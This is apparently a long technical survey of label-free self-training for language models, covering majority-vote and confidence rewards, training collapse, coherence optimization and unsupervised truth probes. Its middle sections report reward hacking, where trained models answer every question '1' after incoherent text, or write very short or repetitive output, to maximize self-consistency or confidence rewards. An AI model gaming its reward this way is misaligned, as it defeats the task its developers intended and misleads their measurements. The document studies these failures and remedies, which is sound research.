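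The calculation uses the latest model as the reference after every update. If the reference were always the original model, "four" would stay at 0.64. The penalty is also much weaker in practice. He and colleagues tested β = 0.005, which makes the factor e²⁰⁰. A full update would then make the model almost certain at once, but each step of real training moves it only slightly towards p*.

Under the paper's convergence theorem, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 and the total probability of all other answers approaches 0. Near the end, that total is multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. The second assumption is not quite enough to guarantee this limit, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. The stated rate therefore describes full updates.

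The first assumption is reasonable when the sample is large. These experiments usually sample only eight solutions per problem, and at that size "five" would outnumber "four" in about 36% of the first votes. The updates from those votes would push the model towards the correct answer. A correct answer that starts slightly behind can therefore still win, but it can also disappear from the samples. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this disappearance.

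He et al. checked the theorem by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 solutions per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its probability, initially between 7% and 15%, rose to more than 98% within 50 steps.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 problems, with an entropy reward instead of votes. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model surer of the answer it already preferred. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the highest-scoring solution in each sample was usually correct.

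### Rise and collapse

The same researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. At first, training with majority votes worked as well as training with the correct answers, or slightly better. Later, accuracy on the tests fell while the share of solutions that agreed with the majority kept rising.

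He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning four settings for each of five rewards. Nearly every combination eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. Although a vote among 32 solutions is more reliable than a vote among eight, training with 32 collapsed within 180 steps, while training with eight stayed stable for a full pass. A larger sample also strengthens the majority signal, which speeds up sharpening. The 1.7-billion-parameter model lasted longer than the 4-billion-parameter one. Adding the KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

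Shafayat and colleagues saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On problems from past AIME competitions or the MATH dataset, training with majority votes worked as well as training with golden labels, although longer training on MATH also ended in collapse. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level eventually reached with golden labels, and then fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with incoherent text followed by the final answer "1".

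A model that always answers "1" earns the highest possible reward, because the vote compares only solutions to the same question and these always agree. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) measures such a collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer was 1, while the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The paper proposes leaving the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so that the reward can strengthen the reasoning but not the answer directly. With that change, accuracy stayed close to the level achieved with golden labels.

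Confidence rewards fail in other ways, which He and colleagues trace to their formulas:

- **Very short answers.** One reward is the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. The model learned to write very little.
- **Repetition.** Entropy rewards average over the tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model can lower its average entropy by adding more of it. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, another 100 fully predictable tokens bring the average down to 0.25.
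- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Self-certainty was the least sensitive to the settings, but it also brought smaller gains.

Models differ greatly in how long they can train before collapsing. Under majority voting, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on worked reasoning stayed stable throughout. He and colleagues propose using the time until collapse as a test for choosing models for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training with golden labels, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They describe the test as label-free, but it requires golden labels because they define collapse as the step at which the rewards match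 the true rewards less than 1% of the time.

### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies, the simplest of which is to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so ground-truth labels for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to find a good stopping point. Using even these few labels means the method no longer relies on consistency alone.

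Another remedy is to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep them as fixed pseudo-labels, so that the model being trained can no longer raise its reward by changing the majority. This made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to the original method's.

The third approach is to train only on the easiest third of the problems. Shafayat and colleagues chose these either by the model's accuracy, which requires golden labels, or by the size of the majority, which doesn't. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and both did nearly as well as training on the full dataset with golden labels. The average reward quickly settled around 0.9, which left little to gain from gaming it. The researchers caution that longer training could still cause collapse.

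### Why small datasets are safer

He and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384 but kept the number of steps at 600. Training was stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same results. Training directly on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 test was also stable, and it improved accuracy on AIME 2024. Methods like TTRL, which train on small test sets, therefore run in the conditions where collapse is least likely.

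Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon reaches a unanimous answer on each problem in a small dataset. Every answer to a problem then earns the same reward, so none differs from the average and training effectively stops. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, so training continues to push them toward agreement.

This explains why small datasets stop changing the model, but not why large ones lead to a single answer for everything. The convergence theorem doesn't explain it either, since it treats each problem separately and leaves each one with its own initial majority answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the cause is the parameters that problems share. In a simplified model with two possible answers, each problem i changes as follows:

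dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · ⟨F⟩

Here zᵢ measures which answer the model prefers and how strongly, and F(zᵢ) is the average push from the vote towards that answer. N is the number of problems, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of a parameter that moves all the answers together, and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems.

The first term sharpens the model's answers to each problem separately, and it shrinks as N grows because each problem comes up less often. The second term doesn't shrink, since every problem updates the shared parameter. With many problems, the individual answers take longer to settle, and a small accidental preference for one answer has time to grow until it overrides them. Answers are harder to override on problems where the model is already confident, which fits the success of training on easy ones.

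Ding tested the idea by having a small Transformer judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version in which no parameter could shift all the answers the same way never collapsed, but the collapses returned when Ding put such a parameter back. The theory's predictions matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, and the network mostly collapsed more often than predicted. A bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern took over. Ding did not run the test on a large language model, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

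### Can training on wrong answers help?

He and colleagues also picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and trained on those. After 100 steps, none of the votes was correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. In a related test, they trained on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-scoring solutions were mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training data went from wrong to right, but they were a favourable choice because both had improved in the earlier experiment with 25 single problems.

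*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why wrong votes do so little harm. Each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The harm therefore depends on whether the errors from many wrong votes add up or cancel out.

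The researchers computed two updates from the same solutions, one using majority votes as labels and the other using the known correct answers. They measured the cosine between the updates, which is 1 if their directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five Qwen and Llama models. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

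Flipping 20% of the golden-label rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on solution length reduced it to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Confidence rewards also err systematically, because they favour the same style of solution on every problem. With an adjustment for length, self-certainty reached a cosine of at least 0.94 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models.

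*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) seems to contradict this. It attributes the collapse to wrong pseudo-labels and shows that training is stable without them. The two results are compatible if the errors differ from problem to problem and cancel out early in training, but all push the same way once the model starts to favour "1" everywhere. Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps, too briefly to observe that change, but they found that the errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than chance would predict.

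Golden labels also kept an advantage in their runs. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with golden labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples had risen only 2.6 points with votes, against 9.9 with golden labels. Training on votes mostly made the model's single answers match the majority answers it already gave.

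Wilson and colleagues also question the fixed pseudo-labels that Shafayat and colleagues recommend. Votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but they reproduced much less of the update that golden labels would give. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for stability in a long training run.

The idea that errors cancel out is less convincing for the 32 problems where almost every vote was wrong, since there were few correct votes to outweigh the errors. Another possibility is that the improvement had little to do with the content of the reward.

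### How much of the gain depends on the reward?

Some models improve even when the reward is random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model behind TTRL's best-known result. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while ground-truth labels raised it by 29.1, so about three-quarters of the improvement required no information about which answers were correct. Llama and OLMo models given the same treatment improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

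Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.10 can't rise above 0.12, but the limit never restricts the rise of a token at 0.90, because a 20% increase would take it above 1. On this explanation, even random rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code, which helps it with mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rival account, in which this effect is too small to matter and strong models benefit in general, as do some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

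The other main explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same sign of contamination in Qwen3-8B but no memorization effect in Llama or OLMo. *Exploration vs Exploitation* considers its training problems uncontaminated because none of its datasets is among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources, but this is weaker evidence than a test with new problems.

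*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares correct rewards with three controls: a coin flip, rewards only for wrong answers, and rewards only for solutions that match an incorrect majority answer. According to the summary in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), correct rewards led to lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

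Some of the remaining gain may not come from better reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also looks at LiveMathBench, where the same spurious training brought only a small improvement. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, probably because it learned to present its solutions in the expected format.

The most informative TTRL results are therefore those on other model families and newer tests. Wang and colleagues provide both:

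| Model | Test | Before | After majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 49.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 11.5% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 20.7% | 27.4% |

Llama's gain of about 14 points on MATH-500 is hard to attribute to memorized answers, and random rewards did little for Llama models. On AIME 2025, the Qwen models gained seven or eight points, which is about two of the 30 problems. Those problems are newer than Qwen2.5-Math but not Qwen3. These gains are much smaller than the 37 points that Zuo and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The table has no random-reward runs for comparison, so part of the gains may still come from learning the format.

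Wilson and colleagues compared gradient updates from different rewards with the update from golden labels. The random-reward update had almost nothing in common with it, however large the batch, while the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction on both Qwen and Llama. Majority votes therefore carry information about correctness, at least early in training, but less than the large gains on older Qwen benchmarks suggest.

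## Where does the extra accuracy come from?

The extra accuracy comes from what the model learned from human text during pretraining. Its answer to a single prompt draws on only part of that knowledge. Comparing many of its answers can bring out more, just as a student can correct some exam mistakes by checking the answers against each other, without opening a book. The consistency training adds no new information about the right answers, apart from what people put into the prompts and the consistency rules.

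*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats self-improvement as a problem of computation, not information. Its theory suits rewards based on confidence or majority votes, which compare answers to the same question. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) develops a different theory, which suits methods such as ICM that compare answers to different questions.

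### Answers that fit together

Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them together. The model answers the questions in sequence, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and the logarithms add up:

χ = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | sₙ, all earlier questions and answers)

Here sₙ is a question and aₙ is its answer. The order of the questions makes no difference for an ideal reasoner, but a language model's predictions depend somewhat on the order of the examples in the prompt.

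The two questions in their example are which sauce someone puts on burgers and which they use for fries. The table gives the probability of each pair of answers.

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For burgers alone, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.30, while mustard and "other" have 0.35 each. The figures for fries are similar, so a model that answered each question separately would never choose mayonnaise. But mayonnaise for both is the most likely pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.30 = −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 = −2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

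The most coherent answers are not always the most accurate. Suppose the table describes people's real tastes. Guessing mayonnaise twice gets both answers right for 30% of people and neither for the rest, an average of 0.6 right answers out of two. Guessing mustard and ketchup averages 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. So a model whose separate answers already reflected everything it knew would gain no accuracy on average from becoming more coherent, and could lose some.

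Coherence can help because real models fall short of that ideal. A single prompt may leave the task unclear, which fits the finding by Shrivastava and colleagues that even randomly labelled examples close much of the gap to golden labels. Models also contradict themselves across contexts. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a model tends to answer in whichever voice was most common in its training text for that context, without reconciling the different voices.

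### Why coherent answers are short to describe

Coherence also measures how much a set of answers can be compressed. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message with probability p, so the mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Maximizing coherence therefore means looking for the answers with the shortest description.

The model saves more bits when many answers follow one rule. If it has inferred the rule and gives each label a probability of 0.9, each label takes 0.15 bits to encode, so a hundred labels take about 15 bits, compared with about 100 bits for random labels.

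Intuitively, coherence should favour the truth because correct answers to many arithmetic problems follow from the same few rules, while careless mistakes have many different causes and take longer to describe. But a mistake that the model makes in the same way every time also has a short description.

### Searching for coherent answers

There are too many possible sets of answers to compare them all, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. It picks a question at random, discards its answer and has the model answer again with all the other answers in the prompt. It raises the model's probabilities to the power β before drawing the new answer, so a higher β favours likely answers more strongly. In the long run, each set of answers appears with a probability proportional to 2^(βχ). The mayonnaise pair would appear 30% of the time with β = 1, about 68% with β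 = 4 and about 98% with β = 10.

The zeros in the table would prevent this, however. If the current answers are mustard and ketchup, the search has zero probability of changing either one to mayonnaise, and it never changes both at once. This is why the convergence theorem applies only if the search can reach every set of answers. Suppose the zeros were 0.01 and each 0.175 were 0.165. When the search next redrew the burger answer, it would choose mayonnaise with a probability of 2.9% at β = 1, but only about one in 150,000 at β = 4. A strong preference for coherence can therefore keep the search at a poor set of answers for a long time, and the theorem sets no limit on how long.

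ICM's score measures how well each label can be predicted from all the others, so it leaves out how plausible the whole set was to begin with. In the sauce example, each mayonnaise answer makes the other certain, so the pair gets the highest possible mutual predictability, 0. It would still get 0 if only 1% of people chose mayonnaise for both and the rest were spread evenly over the other four pairs. Its coherence would then be −6.64, far below the −2.01 for mustard and ketchup.

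Philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity among beliefs that all support one another. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree more closely when there are many questions, because once the prompt contains enough examples, further ones add little.

The simplest form of bootstrapping goes through the questions once and adds each answer to the prompt for the next. At β = 1 it produces sets of answers with the same probabilities as Gibbs sampling, so it gives the mayonnaise pair only 30% of the time. Qiu and colleagues prove that the two methods stay close when β is near 1, but not at the higher values that favour the most coherent answers. Repeated rounds of bootstrapping probably come closer to Gibbs sampling, since they revisit earlier answers.

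### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues turn the intuition about short descriptions into a guarantee, but it requires labels. Suppose that N questions, chosen at random, have known answers. Let α be the share of all questions that a set of answers gets right, and α_train the share it gets right among the labelled ones. Theorem 5.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies:

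|α − α_train| ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

The more coherent the answers are, the better their accuracy on the labelled questions predicts their accuracy on all the questions. For answers that take 100 bits to describe, with 2,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies differ by at most 23 percentage points. With 100 labelled questions the limit is more than 100 points, so the theorem is uninformative, and with no labels the limit is infinite. The theorem also doesn't imply that coherent answers are accurate. Coherent answers that do badly on the labelled questions probably do badly on the others too.

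Theorem 5.5 is about which probabilities to use when measuring coherence. They can come from any prior P, meaning a distribution over complete sets of answers. The learner chooses the answers that maximize α_train minus the limit in Theorem 5.2, with log₂ P in place of χ. With probability 1 − δ, their accuracy then satisfies:

α ≥ E_Q[α] − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) − √((2 + o(1)) / (N log₂(1/δ))) · (H[Q] + KL[Q ‖ P])

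Q can be the distribution that the correct answers come from, and E_Q[α] is the average accuracy of answers drawn from it. The entropy H[Q] is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs for each answer. KL[Q ‖ P] is the number of extra bits needed on average when the code is designed for P instead. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero. The published formula adds H[Q], but the proof gives a minus sign.

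Only the KL term depends on P, so the guarantee is strongest when P is as close as possible to Q. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice for P, because pretraining fits it to the largest available sample of human text.

The theorem applies only when log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. If the answers take 100 bits, 1,000 would be a reasonable value for log₂(1/δ). The first penalty is then √(2,000/N), where N is the number of labelled examples. This is at least 1 when N is 2,000 or less, and 0.1 when N is 200,000. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for datasets of the size used to test ICM. Qiu and colleagues warn that the prior with the best worst-case guarantee need not work best in practice. They also have not compared coherence with other ways of preventing overfitting.

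### What remains when there are no labels

For methods that use no labels, the theory depends on Conjecture 5.9. Its starting point is a basic rule of probability:

P(new | old) · P(old) = P(old | new) · P(new)

"Old" stands for the pretraining data and "new" for the answers the search chooses. The pretraining data are fixed, so P(old) is constant. Choosing answers that are likely given the pretraining data is therefore the same as choosing answers that are easy to describe and that make the pretraining data easy to predict. In this sense, the pretraining data replace the labelled examples.

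Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing coherence alone gives the same result as the method with labels, provided the number of unlabelled questions is right. They assume that log-probability rises linearly with accuracy and that averages converge as the number of questions grows. They prove neither assumption in general and call the argument heuristic.

The right number of questions is also hard to determine because it is proportional to the number of relevant examples in the pretraining data. With too many unlabelled questions, the search can move away from what the model learned in pretraining. Human text may contain few relevant examples of problems that people can't solve or judge, so the conjecture offers the least support there, where developers would most like to do without an evaluator.

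The experiments by Qiu and colleagues are small but fit the idea that coherence recovers abilities the model already has. They ran 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling on 100 GSM8K questions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and repeated this 100 times for each setting. Accuracy on 200 separate questions rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with its own prompts, so the sampling may have done little more than make up for a poor prompt.

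With the setting that kept 85% of the answers in each round, accuracy on the original 100 questions rose from 25% to 28% in one version of the experiment and from 23% to 40% in another. The paper describes the set-up as the same in both and doesn't explain the difference.

Another test shows how making answers more coherent can make them worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues say they picked a set-up in which the effect was especially clear.

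Another experiment compared different kinds of model as priors by measuring how well coherence matched the ratings of eight chat models on LMArena, a site where users compare responses. As the priors grew larger, the match improved most for pretrained models and least for models trained to be helpful and safe. This agrees with Theorem 5.5, but eight chat models is a small sample, and users' preferences are an imperfect measure of truth.

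### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the responses with the highest self-reward, a score computed from the model itself. The score can be the response's log-probability or its share of the votes. They assume that models are better at judging answers than at producing them, so training a model on its own judgments can improve its answers.

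For log-probability, part of this gap arises because computing the probability of a finished solution takes one run of the model, while finding the most probable solution can require an enormous search. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always find it. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings, and with "B" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. Choosing token by token gives a solution with a probability of 0.2, although the one starting with "B" has a probability of 0.4. Once a solution has more than half the total probability, this procedure always finds it, so training only has to raise the most probable solution above that level.

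Training can reach the best solution only if the model sometimes produces it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = E[1 / π(y* | x)]

Here π is the original model, and y* is its most probable solution to problem x. If that solution has a probability of 1/20 on every problem, C is 20. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples that any method in their framework needs grows roughly in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual solutions can sometimes avoid this limit.

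These theorems concern only whether training finds the response with the highest self-reward. Whether that response is correct depends on the model and the task. Huang and colleagues found that, for every model and task they tried, choosing the most probable of 50 solutions was more accurate than taking one random sample. But it didn't always beat greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the chosen solutions raised its accuracy by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to its accuracy with greedy decoding. They reported the best point in each training run, so a developer without labels to identify that point may get smaller gains.

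Choosing among more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide or because the method tended to select short answers that left out the reasoning. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles, and its results also suggest that self-improvement requires some initial skill. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms. On these puzzles, a model apparently needed an initial accuracy of about 30% before its own checking provided more signal than noise.

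*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap between producing and judging answers to model the whole of training and estimate where improvement will stop. Neither version of the theory covers the sauce example. Mayonnaise isn't the most likely answer to either question, so sharpening each answer separately would never lead to it. A method would have to consider the questions together to choose it.

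### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers studied a similar puzzle long before language models. In 1946, C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report is weak evidence, but false witnesses could have told many different stories, so they would be unlikely to agree by chance. Olsson (2003, revised 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, reviews the debate that followed. Let A be the claim that John was at the crime scene, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that he was. Agreement raises the probability of A if the reports meet two conditions:

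- **Independence:** P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and the same holds if A is false. Once we know whether John was there, one report tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Individual credibility:** P(A | E₁) > P(A), and the same for E₂. Each report is at least weak evidence by itself.

Suppose A has a probability of 10% before anyone testifies, and each witness is twice as likely to place John at the scene if he was there as if he wasn't. One report raises the probability to 18%, two to 31%, five to 78% and ten to 99%. If witnesses were equally likely to place him there whether or not he was, the probability would stay at 10% however many agreed. Michael Huemer and Olsson proved that, given this definition of independence, independent reports need some credibility of their own, contrary to what Laurence BonJour had argued.

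Even when both conditions hold, more coherent reports are not always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann constructed two sets of reports such that one is more probable when the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other when they are more reliable. A measure of coherence depends only on what the witnesses report, so it ranks the sets the same way in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who agree completely. Coherence can still be a useful guide. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one.

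Joint probability, which Qiu and colleagues call coherence, is also a poor measure of how well reports agree. Olsson compares two witnesses who both name John with two who say "John or James" and "John or Mary". The joint probability is the same in both cases, although only the first pair agree fully. Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the joint probability by the product of the separate probabilities, which measures how much more likely the reports are to be true together than if they were independent.

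Qiu and colleagues used the logarithm of Shogenji's measure in one experiment. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions and convincing but wrong ones for groups of related mathematics problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the wrong solutions higher probabilities when it judged them directly, but Shogenji's measure, computed with the same model, was higher for the honest ones. GPT-5 made the errors on request, and these may be easier to detect than errors a model makes by itself.

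Answers from a single model break the independence condition even when they are drawn separately, because they can share the model's mistakes. Imagine a model that always gets the same 80% of questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. One answer from this model is right 80% of the time, and drawing 29 more doesn't improve accuracy because they are all identical to the first.

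Real models vary more than this, but their mistakes still tend to repeat. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) attributes this to systematic errors that stay the same whatever the random seed, and reports that assigning different reasoning strategies to different attempts did not solve the problem. Written reasoning can make it worse. In 74,944 samples from models with reasoning switched on or off, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning concentrated the errors, which makes agreement weaker evidence of correctness. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of different models can be more accurate than repeated answers from one model of similar ability if the panel models' errors differ.

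Unlike repeated reports of one fact, ICM's labels concern different claims, but they too come from a single source, the model. If the model misunderstands the task in the same way for every claim, that misunderstanding will make its labels agree.

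## Does the signal pick out the concept the task is about?

The consistency signal reliably picks out the intended concept only when no other concept is more prominent in the model's representation of the data. Naming the concept in the prompt does not always help. When researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, for example, most methods sorted the statements by whether they leaned left or right.

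Farquhar and colleagues had already found that unsupervised probes pick up whatever feature is most prominent. Canavan and colleagues extended the tests to prompting methods, to probes trained on easy labelled data, and to datasets in which the competing concept occurs naturally. They also tested training data with far more correct examples than incorrect ones, or the reverse, and questions that have no right answer. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that simple bootstrapping succeeded on data with none of these difficulties.

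### How the tests worked

The experiments simulate the situation of a developer who has a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of a hard task, and labelled examples of a much easier one. Canavan and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the competing-concept tests, the 70-billion-parameter version for questions without a right answer, and both for one of the imbalance tests. The models had to judge each claim without first writing out their reasoning.

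The prompting methods were zero-shot prediction, prompts with randomly labelled examples, and bootstrapping. Each scored a claim's truth as the log probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative one. The probes included CCS, PCA and random directions. The researchers trained another probe on labelled statements comparing the size of two numbers, hoping it would generalize from this easy task to harder ones. As upper limits, they used prompts with golden labels and a probe trained on golden labels for the task itself.

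The researchers used labels to choose the layer and orientation of the unsupervised probes, as Wen and colleagues had done with CCS. They read the activations at the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems. Using labels in this way favoured the unsupervised probes.

### Competing concepts

In the first test, Canavan and colleagues showed the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and asked whether the first one shown was more correct than the second. They then added a sentence in which someone unsure of the answer reports a professor's answer. The professor's answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so it was right half the time.

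Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Altering the punctuation of a randomly chosen solution, for example by replacing full stops with exclamation marks, usually changed accuracy by less than five points. Rewriting a solution in the past or future tense usually changed accuracy by less than two points. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

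Salience may not be the whole explanation. A professor's answer is normally good evidence, and nothing in the prompt warned that this professor was unreliable. A model that can't solve the problem without written reasoning might sensibly favour the professor's solution, in which case it would be judging correctness from misleading evidence rather than tracking the wrong concept. Exclamation marks and verb tenses aren't evidence about the answer, which could also explain why they did less harm.

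The political statements are a better test because they needed no planted distraction. They come from LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the labels each method produced matched political leaning better than correctness. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched political leaning better, except those from ensembles of PCA probes.

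The results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. If the researchers had asked only about toxicity and political leaning, they would have concluded that the methods follow the prompt.

In these failures, the prompt named the desired concept in plain words, unlike in the sun-poem task, where nothing in the prompt identified it. ICM relies on words such as "harmless" in the prompt, so it may also fail when another concept is prominent enough. Llama may also have known too little about some of the LIAR statements to judge them, which would have made it more likely to pick up on political leaning instead.

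### Can salience be measured beforehand?

Canavan and colleagues infer from the results which features are salient. They call political leaning more salient than correctness because the methods found political leaning, so salience doesn't yet predict which datasets the methods will fail on.

The ranked directions from Schouten and Bloem come closer to predicting whether CCS will work reliably. Their method gives each direction an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly that direction separates the two texts in each pair. When one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in one main respect. One eigenvalue dominated on Amazon reviews, where CCS worked reliably. Two stood out on COPA, where sentiment competed with truth, and the eigenvalues were more evenly spread on a dataset of logical inferences. CCS was consistently less reliable on datasets where no single eigenvalue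 dominated.

Developers could use the eigenvalues as an early warning, because computing them requires no labels. But a single large eigenvalue doesn't show that the dominant direction is truth. If political leaning were the strongest feature in a dataset, the eigenvalues would look as reassuring as they do for Amazon reviews.

### What happens when most examples have the same label?

Developers often don't know what share of their unlabelled examples is correct. If they are looking for rare failures, nearly all the examples may belong to one class. This should be a problem for CCS and PCA because both begin by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts.

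A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that every true text has the value 1 along the model's truth direction and every false text has the value −1. If a share q of the claims is correct, the "Yes" texts have an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Subtracting that average gives:

correct claims: 1 − (2q − 1) = 2(1 − q)

incorrect claims: −1 − (2q − 1) = −2q

variance along the truth direction = 4q(1 − q)

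With balanced data, the variance is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. With 99% correct claims it is 0.04, and with 100% it is 0. A method that selects high-variance directions should then fail to find truth. The formula gives the same values for incorrect claims, so a training set with only incorrect solutions should be just as harmful.

The experiments on GSM8K confirmed only half of this. When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. But when every training solution was incorrect, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

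One possible explanation is that the model does not represent all incorrect solutions as equally wrong. The calculation puts every false text at −1, but the model may place a solution with an absurd answer further from the truth than one with a small slip. Incorrect solutions would then vary along the truth direction even without any correct solutions for comparison. Correct solutions may vary less. Researchers could test this by measuring each group's spread along the direction that a supervised probe finds.

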